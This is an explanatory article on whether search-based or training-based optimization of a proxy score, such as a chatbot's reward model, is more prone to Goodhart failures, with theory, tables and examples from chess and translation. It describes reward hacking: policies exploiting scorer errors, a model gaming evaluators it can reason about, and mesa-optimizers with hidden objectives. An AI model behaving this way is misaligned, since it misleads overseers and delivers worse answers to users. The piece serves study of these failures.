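# Amortized and Direct Optimization: Which Is More Prone to Goodhart Failures?

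## Proxies, optimization and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less trustworthy once someone starts optimizing it. In artificial intelligence, the measure is usually a score that a computer can calculate, used in place of a quality that it can't. The two broad ways to optimize such a score are direct and amortized optimization. In direct optimization, a system searches for a high-scoring output each time it receives a problem. In amortized optimization, developers train the system beforehand on many problems so that it produces high-scoring outputs without searching.

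Suppose a company wants its chatbot's answers to be helpful and true. Staff cannot check every answer, so the company builds a second neural network that scores each answer to a question, giving higher scores to answers that people would probably prefer. The company can have the chatbot write a hundred answers to each customer's question and send the one with the highest score. Or it can spend some weeks training the chatbot against these scores until its first answer scores high, and send that answer.

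Both methods are used in practice. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use relatives of the sampling method to spend extra computing power on a query. Sampling leaves the chatbot itself unchanged, whereas training against a scorer, a common step in building a chatbot, changes it. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) consider both uses in *RewardBench 2*, a set of tests for such scorers.

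The scorer makes mistakes. If it gives high marks to confident-sounding answers, both sampling and training will produce more of them, and some will be false. Researchers disagree about which method leaves customers worse off, given the same flawed scorer. Some expect training to do less damage because a trained network can only apply to new questions what it learned from old ones. Others expect training to do as much damage as sampling, in a form that is harder to notice.

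### The parts of the problem

The company's true objective is answers that are helpful and true. Nobody can write that objective down as a formula, so the company optimizes a proxy, a measurable score that takes its place. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses r\*(x, y) for the true worth of answer y to prompt x and r̃(x, y) for its proxy score, and calls the difference r\* − r̃ the proxy gap. A proxy can still be useful when its scores are inaccurate. By the survey's definition, the problem starts when it ranks answers in the wrong order.

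An exploit is a feature of an answer that raises the proxy without raising the true objective. Wang and colleagues mention an authoritative tone and attractive formatting. Lambert adds long, confident answers that help no more than plain ones, and repeated rare tokens (the words and word fragments from which language models build text) that score well because of some accident in the scorer's training. An exploit can arise without anyone intending it, because the optimization favours any feature that raises the score.

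The company's scorer is a reward model, a network that learns from comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. For each prompt, a person or sometimes an automated judge marks one of two answers as chosen and the other as rejected. Training then adjusts the network until the difference between its two scores predicts the choice. In the standard formula, which Malik and colleagues use, equal scores predict that people will split evenly between the two answers. A lead of one point predicts that about 73 percent will choose the higher scorer, and a lead of two points about 88 percent. The comparisons record what people chose but not why, so the network may learn to reward any feature that went along with their choices, which is one way exploits can arise.

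A policy is a function from a situation to an action, or to a set of probabilities over possible actions. The chatbot is a policy because it assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces an answer to each of many prompts, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring answers more likely. The alternative is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

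Researchers usually measure how far optimization has moved a system's answers from where they began with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It compares the original and optimized distributions over answers and measures how much likelier the optimized answers have become, on average and on a logarithmic scale. The divergence is zero if every answer has the same probability under both distributions, and it grows as the optimized system produces more answers that the original would rarely have produced. It is measured in nats, and one nat means, roughly, that a typical optimized answer is now 2.7 times as likely as before. The measure applies to sampling as well as to training, because sending customers only the highest-scoring of a hundred answers also changes which answers they receive.

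KL divergence measures only how far a policy has moved from its starting point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that a policy can move far without improving on either the proxy or the true objective, and that a small, well-targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal. They advise against using KL divergence to compare how much optimization different methods apply.

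One confusion is worth clearing up early. A policy that exploits a reward model has not necessarily overfitted. As Lambert explains the difference, an overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on fresh examples of the same task, by the same measure. A policy that exploits its proxy may go on scoring well on fresh prompts. The score was never quite the right one. (Some theorists count overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, with the score on the training examples as the proxy. That is consistent with Lambert's point, though it makes the law very broad.)

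### Four variants of the law

The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975 that a statistical pattern is liable to break down when someone uses it as a means of control. A later wording is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit this wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Neither wording gives a mechanism. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, and most later work on reward models uses their names for these mechanisms.

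Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the proxy equals the true objective plus random error, selecting for high scores favors both quality and errors that raise the score. Several of the company's hundred answers may be about equally good, and the winner will tend to be one that the reward model overrated by chance. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable because every inexact measure has it.

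Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches cases where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Gao and colleagues illustrate it with the length of answers. If the company's reward model was trained on comparisons between answers of fifty to four hundred words, and the longer answer was usually better, the model may extend the pattern without limit and give its top score to a three-thousand-word answer that most customers would abandon halfway. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes of this failure. The model may have fitted too simple a rule to the range in its data, or the world may work differently outside that range, in which case even a perfect fit to the data would not have helped.

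Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy and a goal are correlated for a reason that the optimization bypasses. Answer length and quality, for example, are correlated because more information tends to make an answer both longer and better. A chatbot that pads its answers makes them longer without adding information, so its score rises while their quality stays the same.

Researchers disagree about what counts as causal Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the term for interventions, in which somebody acts on the system that connects the measure to the goal. On their account, selecting from what already exists does not qualify, and a mistake about causes then shows up as regressional or extremal error. Gao and colleagues treat causal Goodhart as a generalization of the regressional kind and allow that selection alone can cause it. Their broader usage is probably more practical for the company,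 because a padded answer is equally useless to the customer whether the chatbot learned to pad or the company picked the padded draft out of a hundred.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent that has its own aims and acts with the measure in mind. If the chatbot could work out how the reward model scores answers, and had some aim other than helping customers, it could write answers to suit the reward model and leave out whatever would lose it points. Gao and colleagues set this variant aside in 2022 because their language models were not powerful enough for such strategies, and they warned that their findings might no longer hold once models were. This warning has become more pressing because current large models, according to Wang and colleagues, can reason about how people and programs evaluate them.

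The four kinds of Goodhart failure often occur together, as Manheim and Garrabrant say, and a single exploit may fit several labels. Overlong answers can be an extremal failure, a causal one or both, depending on why length predicted quality.

### Scores that are too high and scores that lead downhill

In the milder of these failures, a reward model overestimates the quality of the chosen answer, but that answer is still the best one available. In the harmful ones, optimizing harder for a higher score makes the answers worse than less optimization would have.

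In 2006, the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler gave an example of disappointment without harm, which the online entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces. Three options are each worth exactly zero, and the estimate of each option's value has an error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 on average. Someone who picks that option will therefore be disappointed by 0.85 on average, but they lose nothing by picking it because the other two options are also worth zero.

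Gao and colleagues work out the same idea for a reward model with purely regressional error. Assume that the quality of answers follows a bell curve and that the error is independent of quality and follows a bell curve too. Then, for an answer with a given score,

expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × V(quality) / (V(quality) + V(error)),

where V stands for variance, a measure of spread. If quality has three times the variance of the error, each extra point of score brings three quarters of a point of quality. The fraction shrinks as the error grows, but it never turns negative. Under these assumptions a higher score is always good news, only less good than it looks, and the company should go on choosing the top scorer. A fall in quality has to come from somewhere else: from errors with a different distribution, or from one of the other three variants.

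*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms (2026)* contains a small example of such a fall, in which a chatbot has three possible answers to a prompt. It gives answer A 49 percent of the time, B 49 percent and C 2 percent.

| Answer | How often | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy is useful on ordinary output because it correctly ranks A above B, and C is rare. But C has the highest score and the lowest quality. Without optimization, the average quality is about 0.74. If the company draws four answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the average rises to about 0.84, because the four usually include A but not C. If it draws a hundred, the chance that C is among them is about 87 percent, and the average drops to about 0.47. Training can follow the same pattern, with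 quality improving as the policy comes to favour A over B, then falling to 0.4 if the policy goes on to give C every time.

Overoptimization is the stage at which further optimization raises the proxy but lowers the true objective. Goodhart failure is a broader term for any case in which optimizing the proxy makes it a worse guide to the true objective, whether or not the true objective falls.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi add a benign form, in which the proxy gradually loses its correlation with quality among the top scorers but quality still rises towards its maximum. They define the weak form as quality staying below some ceiling short of the maximum, and the strong form as quality falling to its minimum.

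Much depends on how often very large errors occur. When errors follow a bell curve, huge ones are so rare that a high score still mostly reflects quality. If the errors have a heavy tail, huge ones are uncommon but frequent enough that they can outweigh quality at the very top of the ranking. El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough guide for the heavy-tailed case. With a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, which most people would consider excellent, selecting more narrowly than the top 49 percent can already be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995, and keeping the best of a hundred answers is about that selective. These figures come from a simple model in which error is independent of quality, and real reward models may not fit it. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the independence assumption and find that the relationship between error and quality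 can also matter a great deal.

The company cannot tell from the score which case it is in, because the score rises in all of them. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can find the breaking point in advance, because that would require knowing the distribution of the proxy's errors, and therefore having a usable formula for the true objective, which the company lacks. They also call the strong form a plausible default for general-purpose AI under continued optimization. The theorems alone do not support a claim this broad, since the proofs cover only particular families of distributions. The company can still have people rate a sample of the optimized answers to see whether quality has begun to fall on prompts like those in the sample.

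## What direct and amortized optimization are

Direct and amortized optimization do their work at different times. Let x be a problem, such as a customer's question or a chess position, let A be the set of possible answers, and let U(x, y) be the score of answer y to problem x. A direct optimizer waits until x arrives and then computes

g(x) = argmax over y in A of U(x, y),

which means the answer in A with the highest score. Few real systems can examine every answer, so the term covers any procedure that compares or improves candidates for the problem at hand by consulting U.

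An amortized optimizer computes

g(x) = f_φ(x).

Here f is a function, usually a neural network, with weights φ. Training fixes φ in advance so that f gives good answers, on average, to problems from some distribution. Given a problem x, f then computes an answer without evaluating U again.

For the chatbot company, U is the reward model's score in both formulas, and neither depends on whether that score is a good measure.

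*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes two main ways to choose φ. One is to find the best answer y\*(x) to each of many problems and train f_φ to copy those answers, by minimizing the average distance between y\*(x) and f_φ(x). The other is to train on the score itself, by maximizing the average of U(x, f_φ(x)). The company would be copying if it had the chatbot write a hundred answers to each of many old questions, then trained it to imitate the best answer to each. Reinforcement learning against the reward model is training on the score.

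Copying needs solutions to copy, which can take a lot of computation to find, and it ignores how much a given departure from the solution lowers the score. Training on the score avoids the need for solutions, but it can get stuck on answers that are better only than nearby ones.

### From statistics to AI safety

To amortize a cost is to spread it out. The term entered machine learning through variational inference, a statistical technique for working out what hidden causes could have produced some data. The goal is to find, for each data point, the distribution over hidden causes that scores best on a measure of fit. Older methods solved this optimization problem separately for each data point. In 2013, the variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate images and other data, popularized training a second network, the encoder, to output a good distribution for any image in one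 step.

In an example from Amos, an encoder processed a batch of 1,024 images of handwritten digits in 0.4 milliseconds, while direct optimization from scratch took 8 seconds to reach the same quality.

The encoder's answers are usually a little worse than the best available. The amortization gap is the size of this shortfall in the score:

gap(x) = U(x, y\*(x)) − U(x, f_φ(x)).

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured the amortization gap by taking trained autoencoders and optimizing the answer for each image separately. The rest of the error, the approximation gap, remains even after separate optimization because the permitted distributions are too simple to fit the true one. With the simplest family of distributions, the amortization gap was 1.3 of 2.8 nats of total error on handwritten digits, 4.2 of 7.3 on pictures of clothing,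 and 37 of 52 on small colour photographs, so its share of the error grew as the images became harder. A larger encoder reduced the amortization gap to 1.1 nats on the digits and 3.1 on the clothing.

The amortization gap is a loss in score, but it may not be a loss in the true objective. In the earlier example of a chatbot with three possible answers, a policy that always gives answer A has an amortization gap of only 0.02, but closing it by switching to C would cut the true quality by more than half. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) makes a related argument in statistics, that a less flexible encoder leaves a larger gap but can also keep the whole model from overfitting its training data.

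In *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) applied the distinction to systems that act. They called direct optimization "iterative" because most such methods improve an answer in repeated steps. In their formulas, the iterative method maximizes an objective for the current situation, while the amortized method maximizes the average of that objective over a dataset of situations.

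Beren Millidge then brought the idea to AI safety in a 2022 post, *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, which introduced the two names used here. Much of the earlier writing about advanced AI had pictured a planner that searches for the action with the highest reward. Millidge pointed out that most modern machine learning is amortized, and argued that the two kinds of optimization probably differ in how safe they are.

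The post defines both terms with equations from variational inference. A reader pointed out in the comments that the equation for direct optimization compares a distribution over one variable with a distribution over two, and that the equations use the same symbol for a system's outputs and its parameters. The reader suggested simpler forms, essentially the two at the head of this section. The mismatch between the distributions is mostly a matter of notation, since the missing factor is the same for every candidate and does not affect which one is chosen. The simpler forms are still better, because a program that searches for a chess move is not fitting a distribution to anything.

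### A chess engine and its imitator

Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, chooses moves by search. It follows possible moves and replies many turns ahead, estimates how good the resulting positions are, and works backwards to find the move that leads to the best position if its opponent replies well. In the formula, x is the position on the board, A is the set of legal moves, and U(x, y) is the estimated chance of winning after move y.

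Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained neural networks to reproduce Stockfish's evaluations without search. They took 10 million games between people and ran Stockfish for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. Their largest network, with 270 million weights, estimates the value of each legal move directly from the position and plays the move with the highest estimate.

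The network reached grandmaster level in fast online games against people. It could not have done so by memorizing positions, since almost every game soon reaches one that was not in the training data. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included Stockfish, as well as AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, each with and without search.

| Player | Search | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
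|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating network | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 s per position | Yes | 2935 | 100% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

The imitating network is rated 412 points below the version of Stockfish that labelled its data, so Stockfish should score about 90% against it. The comparison is a little unfair to the network, which receives only the current position, while the engines also receive the earlier moves. But AlphaZero and Leela also gain more than 400 rating points when search is added to their value networks, so missing history cannot be the main reason for the gap.

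In chess, amortization reduces the computation per move less clearly than its usual description suggests. Stockfish takes about 1.5 seconds to evaluate some 30 legal moves at 50 milliseconds each. The network needs only one run per legal move, yet Ruoss and colleagues call it impractically slow and expect it to do badly in computer tournaments that limit computation. Stockfish's programmers have spent years making its evaluation fast, an advantage that a large general-purpose network lacks. The reduction is clearer in language models. Egbuna, Gaur and colleagues, in *Amortized Latent Steering*, say that optimizing each answer as it is produced takes 10 to 100 times as much computation as ordinary generation, and they replace the repeated steps with a single adjustment computed in advance.

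Before its first move, a searcher needs the rules of the game and some way to evaluate positions. The network also needs solved examples to train on, which here took 8,864 days of computing time to produce. At 1.5 seconds per move, Stockfish could have chosen about 510 million moves in that time. The network would have to play more moves than that to save computing time overall, even if running it took none.

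With unlimited computing power, the searcher would follow every line to the end of the game and play perfectly. Millidge argues that an amortized system would instead converge to the best possible model of the solutions in its training data. For the imitating network, that would be a perfect copy of Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per move, mistakes included. The actual network already has one flaw inherited from its labels, which gave every forced win a value of 100 percent, so nothing in its training favored checkmate in three moves over checkmate in five. In completely winning positions, the network sometimes switched between plans and failed to win, and Ruoss and colleagues had to use Stockfish to settle such cases.

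Millidge's description fits networks that copy solutions, but it fits networks trained on the score much less well. With enough flexibility and training, a network trained on the score maximizes its average score by giving the highest-scoring answer to every problem the training distribution covers, which is the same answer unlimited search would find. The two can still differ on problems outside the distribution, where training has not determined the network's answer. Chatbots that learn from a reward model are trained on a score, so arguments that assume amortized systems only model good solutions need some care when applied to them.

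Chess is also a favorable case for search because looking further ahead replaces Stockfish's estimates with the actual results of games, which makes the score a better guide to winning. More search against a reward model finds answers with higher scores, but doesn't make the scores more accurate.

### Three similar distinctions

Reinforcement learning has an older division between model-based and model-free methods. A model-based method uses a model of how the environment responds to actions, often to plan ahead, while a model-free method learns from experience without one. Millidge's thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), matches model-based methods with iterative inference and model-free methods with amortized inference, "rather cleanly (although not perfectly)". Best-of-n sampling is one exception, because it is direct but uses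 no model of an environment. Amos shows another, a simulated humanoid controlled by an amortized policy trained with a model-based method.

Whether a system chooses one action at a time or a whole sequence is also a separate question. Millidge and colleagues treat it as a second axis, with policies at one end and plans at the other. Most planners are iterative and most policies are amortized, but a network could also learn to output a complete plan in one step. They found no examples of this in 2020, and compared it to the fixed action patterns of animals, which are set sequences of movements that run once triggered.

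Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* makes a different distinction. A selection process can try many options, get feedback on each and keep only its final choice. A control process takes a single path through the world and cannot take back any step. Demski's standard example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which cannot fly several routes and keep the best. A chess program is a controller over the course of a game, because it cannot take moves back, but it uses selection to choose each move. The imitating network is also a controller, though the training that produced it was a selection process. A thermostat is a controller that neither searches nor learns, so it is neither a direct nor an amortized optimizer in the sense used here. Demski presents the distinction as rough and suggests that it may separate two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system.

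Mesa-optimization is the closest of the three to direct optimization. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it is not an optimizer by this definition. The person who designed it did the optimizing. When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, the paper calls the network a mesa-optimizer and the training algorithm the base optimizer.

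Their definition of an optimizer is nearly the same as that of a direct optimizer. One reader of *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a 2023 summary of Millidge's post, remarked that a direct optimizer sounds almost exactly like a mesa-optimizer. The difference is that a mesa-optimizer must arise through training. Programmers wrote Stockfish's search, so Stockfish is a direct optimizer but not a mesa-optimizer. A network that developed such a search in training would be both, and its search would be learned search.

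With learned search, the network's internal objective may differ from the one it was trained on. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in a maze where every door is red. It may end up searching for doors or for red things, and its training record would look the same either way. A company that trained a chatbot on a flawed reward model could therefore get a system that searches for high scores on a third objective, different from both the true objective and the reward model. In 2022, Millidge thought powerful search inside a network was difficult because each run has a fixed number of steps, but was unsure whether this would remain true.

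### Systems that are hard to classify

The imitating chess network is not an entirely clear-cut case, because it estimates a value for each legal move and takes the highest, which looks like an argmax over candidates. Another reader of the 2023 summary raised a similar problem about language models, since one that always outputs its most probable next word also takes an argmax.

A system is direct or amortized only relative to a particular objective. The chess network directly maximizes its own estimates, one move deep, but it is amortized with respect to Stockfish's evaluation, which it learned to predict and no longer uses. The language model maximizes a probability it has computed, which need not measure how good the word is. Best-of-n sampling directly optimizes the reward model's score, not what people would say if asked.

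Best-of-n also relies on a trained policy for its candidates. In the formula, A shrinks from all possible answers to the n that the policy produced. At n = 1 there is no search, and the system is just the policy. As n grows, the reward model has more influence on which answer the customer receives, but answers that the policy almost never writes are still very unlikely to be among the candidates.

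AlphaZero mixes the two more thoroughly. One part of its network suggests promising moves and another estimates the value of positions. The tree search uses both to compare moves in the current position without following every line to the end. It would spend most of its computation on poor moves without the trained network. Removing the search lowers AlphaZero's rating by several hundred points, as the table shows.

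Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, built a system in which training shapes the optimization procedure itself. Their network begins with a rough answer and receives the gradient of the objective, which shows how small changes to the answer would affect its score on this particular case. It outputs an improved answer, receives a new gradient, and repeats:

new answer = f_φ(gradient at the current answer, current answer).

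Ordinary gradient ascent, which takes a fixed-size step uphill each time, is a special case of this rule. The network instead learns how to use the gradient. Amos calls such systems "semi-amortized" because they use the objective while computing an answer, and calls those that don't "fully amortized". *Iterative Amortized Inference* (2025), a later paper with the same main title, sorts methods by whether they learn in advance a starting point, a rule for making updates, or the whole mapping from data to prediction.

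A language model that reasons in text before it answers is the hardest case to classify. Millidge described such reasoning in 2022 as a very basic form of direct optimization. In *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces*, Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar (2026) trained language models on planning problems such as finding a short delivery route. In one version, they had the model propose steps for a tree search while a program removed invalid steps and merged those that differed only in wording. They then amortized the search by training the model to reproduce the steps of the best solution found.

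When the trained model reasons in writing about a new route, it may or may not be searching. It is searching if it writes out several routes, estimates their lengths and picks the shortest, with its own estimates as the score. A long derivation that never considers an alternative is not search in any useful sense.

Astorga and colleagues also prove a result that helps to relate training and search. Suppose the best solution could be any of N equally likely possibilities. Then

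chance of finding it ≤ (information gained about it + log 2) / log N.

To have a 90 percent chance of picking the best of 1,024 possibilities, a system needs at least 8 bits of information about which one is best. It can gain this information by searching for more steps or by learning more from each step, which good training can help it do. Longer search and better training can therefore partly substitute for each other.

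It makes more sense to treat direct and amortized optimization as two separate amounts than as two ends of a spectrum, which is how the 2023 summary describes them. A spectrum rightly avoids a strict division between systems, but it is misleading because it would place AlphaZero, which has a great deal of both training and search, in the middle next to a system with a little of each. Given a stated objective, we can still classify any single step fairly sharply by whether it uses that objective to evaluate the case at hand.

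Even this distinction depends on training covering many problems. Amos notes that if the training distribution contains a single problem, and the weights being trained are the answer to it, then training on the score by gradient steps is the same as optimizing that answer directly. In ordinary training, one set of weights has to serve every problem. The company can therefore compare the two methods by starting from the same chatbot and reward model, then increasing either the number of answers it samples for each question or the amount of training that all the questions share.

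## How search at inference time exploits a proxy's errors

Picking the highest-scoring answer out of a hundred selects for the reward model's mistakes as well as for quality, even when the mistakes are random and the chatbot has no information about how the reward model works. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and so tends to pay more than it is worth.

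### When errors follow a bell curve

Suppose the quality V of the chatbot's answers and the reward model's error X are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The proxy score is their sum, U = V + X. An answer that scores u has an expected quality of u/2, by the earlier formula for regressional error.

| Answers drawn | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality | Expected quality with a perfect scorer | KL divergence (nats) |
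|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 | 1.84 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 5.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 | 12.82 |

With 1,000 answers, 2.29 points of the winner's score are error, and the company would have found an answer worth almost one point more with a perfect scorer. It still does better with 1,000 answers than with 16, and better still with a million, but each further gain takes far more sampling.

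The last column comes from a short calculation. Rank all the answers that the chatbot might give by their score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale. For the best of n to land at rank v, one draw must land there and the other n − 1 must land below it, so the density at v is n·v^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density:

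KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula depends only on n, so it gives the same divergence for an excellent reward model and a useless one. It also assumes that no two draws tie. A real chatbot has a finite list of possible answers and gives some of them often. For that case, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the formula gives an upper bound on the true divergence. For example, if the chatbot always answers a question in the same words, the true divergence is zero even with a thousand draws.

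Bell curves cannot make quality rise and then fall, even if error and quality are related. Majka and El-Mhamdi worked out the case in which the two follow a joint bell curve with covariance C, a measure of how far they move together. Among answers that score above a high threshold t, expected quality is about

t × (V(quality) + C) / (V(quality) + V(error) + 2C),

with V again standing for variance. The fraction does not depend on t, so quality follows a straight line. The line slopes upwards whenever quality varies more than error does. It can slope downwards if error varies more and tends to be large where quality is low, but then the proxy misleads the company from the second sample onwards.

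### When errors have a heavy tail

A heavy tail in the proxy's error can produce the rise and fall. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, explain why by considering how a very high score is most likely to arise. If quality and error both follow bell curves, it most likely combines a fairly large amount of each, because extreme values of either are so rare. Fewer than 1 percent of the values at least four standard deviations above the mean of a bell curve are also at least five above it. Extreme errors are much more common when the error has a heavy tail. For example, if the chance of an error larger than x falls off as 1/x³, about half of the errors larger than 4 are also larger than 5. A very high score then most likely comes from an enormous error on an answer of ordinary quality.

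Their theorem makes this exact. Let V and X be independent, and let X have a heavy tail (the proof needs a slightly stronger property, which the common heavy-tailed distributions have). Let the tail of V be thinner than that of X by more than a linear factor. Then, as t grows,

expected V, given that V + X ≥ t, → average V.

When the errors have the heavier tail, quality rises at first as the company selects harder, then falls back to that of an answer picked at random. Thomas and Kwa call this catastrophic Goodhart. If quality has the heavier tail, nearly all of the selection goes into quality. If the tail of the errors is thinner than any exponential curve, as a bell curve's is, quality keeps rising for as long as better answers exist.

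Errors that are independent of quality never push it below its starting average, however heavy their tail. Quality can fall below that average only if large errors go with poor answers. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case of this kind in which expected quality shrinks in proportion to 1/t^(b−1), where t is the threshold and b measures how quickly the tail of the errors thins out. Doubling the threshold cuts quality to a quarter when b = 3 and to a sixteenth when b = 5. Thinner tails do more damage here because an error of a given size then goes with a worse answer.

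### Why a KL penalty does not help

Developers who train a chatbot against a reward model usually subtract a penalty from the score, proportional to the policy's KL divergence from the original chatbot, to keep the policy to answers the reward model can score accurately. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this fails when the original chatbot's proxy scores have a heavy tail. In that case, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

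Suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x³. A policy that raises the chance of scores above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred increases its average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. A policy can get the same increase with a KL divergence of 0.0024 nats by scoring above 100,000 on one answer in ten thousand. Customers would still receive ordinary answers 99.99 percent of the time, so their experience could hardly have improved despite the much higher average score.

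The theorem applies to policies of any origin, so it covers trained chatbots as well as search. It proves that such a policy exists, but not whether training would find it. Kwa and colleagues expect that to depend on the details of the training. They also prove that if quality and error are independent and both have thin tails, weakening the penalty lets the best policy reach any level of quality.

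Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. They scored 30,000 strings of random word fragments with each model, and used the larger one, Starling 7B, to score 16,000 strings written by a chatbot. Scores for the chatbot's text roughly followed a bell curve. Starling's scores for the random strings were less clear, but could be explained without a heavy tail.

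If the tails are thin, heavy-tailed error cannot explain why quality rose and then fell when Gao and colleagues optimized against real reward models in 2022. Kwa and colleagues think the likely cause is a dependence between error and quality, though they allow that a stronger search might still find heavy tails, or that the reward models Gao and colleagues used had them.

Kwa and colleagues sketch an example in which the tails are thin and the reward model is right on average at every level of quality. Quality follows the standard bell curve. The reward model makes errors with a standard deviation of two on answers within one standard deviation of average quality, and no errors on other answers. Answers that score at least 1 then have an average quality of 0.74, but those that score at least 3 average only 0.34, because most of them are mediocre answers whose scores are inflated by error.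 At extreme scores the average rises back towards 1 without passing it, rather than falling to zero as Kwa and colleagues state, because the best of the mediocre answers need the smallest errors to score that high. A company that searched hard with this reward model would still send out mediocre answers, even though the model scores every outstanding answer without error.

### Sampling and climbing

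Best-of-n selects among candidates without changing them. Other kinds of search start from an answer and change it step by step to raise its score, and they may exploit a proxy differently. Scott Garrabrant, co-author of the four-part classification of Goodhart failures, asked which would have the higher true value if the proxy scored them equally, a point found by random sampling or one found by climbing the proxy's slope.

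Two researchers tested this with small neural networks. One network, trained on 1,023 random points so that its output would vary widely, served as the true objective. A second network of the same design, trained to imitate the first on only 50 points, served as the proxy. The researchers drew a million random points, then created a second set by moving each point 50 gradient steps uphill on the proxy. They sorted both sets into narrow bands of proxy score, compared the true values within each band, and averaged the results over ten runs. The points moved by gradient steps had consistently lower true values than the randomly drawn points with the same proxy score.

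The result reversed when they fitted the proxy's slopes, rather than its values, to those of the true objective. Points reached by climbing the proxy were then better than sampled points with the same proxy score.

A likely explanation is that gradient steps use only the proxy's slope. A network fitted to 50 values can be roughly right about the value of a typical point but still slope the wrong way there, and gradient steps move points to regions where the slopes are misleading. If the proxy's slopes are accurate, following them also increases the true objective. As a check, the researchers also picked the best of 100 random points by proxy score. At each proxy score, this gave the same true value as plain sampling, as expected, because best-of-n changes how often high scores occur without changing the points themselves.

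The opposite ranking could also hold, because a good design may have many slightly worse neighbours that lead up to it, while an exploit may be an isolated spike that hill climbing rarely finds. Which ranking is right depends on the shape of the proxy. Ten runs with tiny networks cannot settle the question for language models, but they show that the answer can change with how the proxy was fitted.

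Climbing can also find high-scoring outputs that best-of-n would practically never find. Kwa and colleagues used gradients to search for strings of word fragments that Starling would score highly. The best string scored 2.24, while the chatbot's own text averaged 0.33. The chatbot would write that string about once in 10^582 attempts.

### Exact search in machine translation

Machine translation provided an earlier example of search that worked too well. A translation network assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a translation's score is the product of the probabilities of its words. There are too many possible translations to list, so programs normally use beam search, which builds sentences word by word and keeps only the few most probable beginnings at each step.

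In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found a way to search exactly for the model's most probable translation. Adding a word can only lower a translation's probability, so a program can safely abandon any beginning that is already less probable than the best complete translation found so far. They used this search to translate 2,169 English sentences into German and measured quality with BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations.

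| Search | BLEU | Most probable translation missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, one word at a time | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, 10 beginnings | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For just over half of the sentences, the network gave the highest probability to an empty translation. Each extra word lowers a translation's probability, and the network had not learned to penalize missing meaning more heavily. Among sentences of more than 40 word fragments, the empty translation was the most probable nearly every time. Ordinary translation programs had worked because their search was too weak to find the output that the proxy scored highest.

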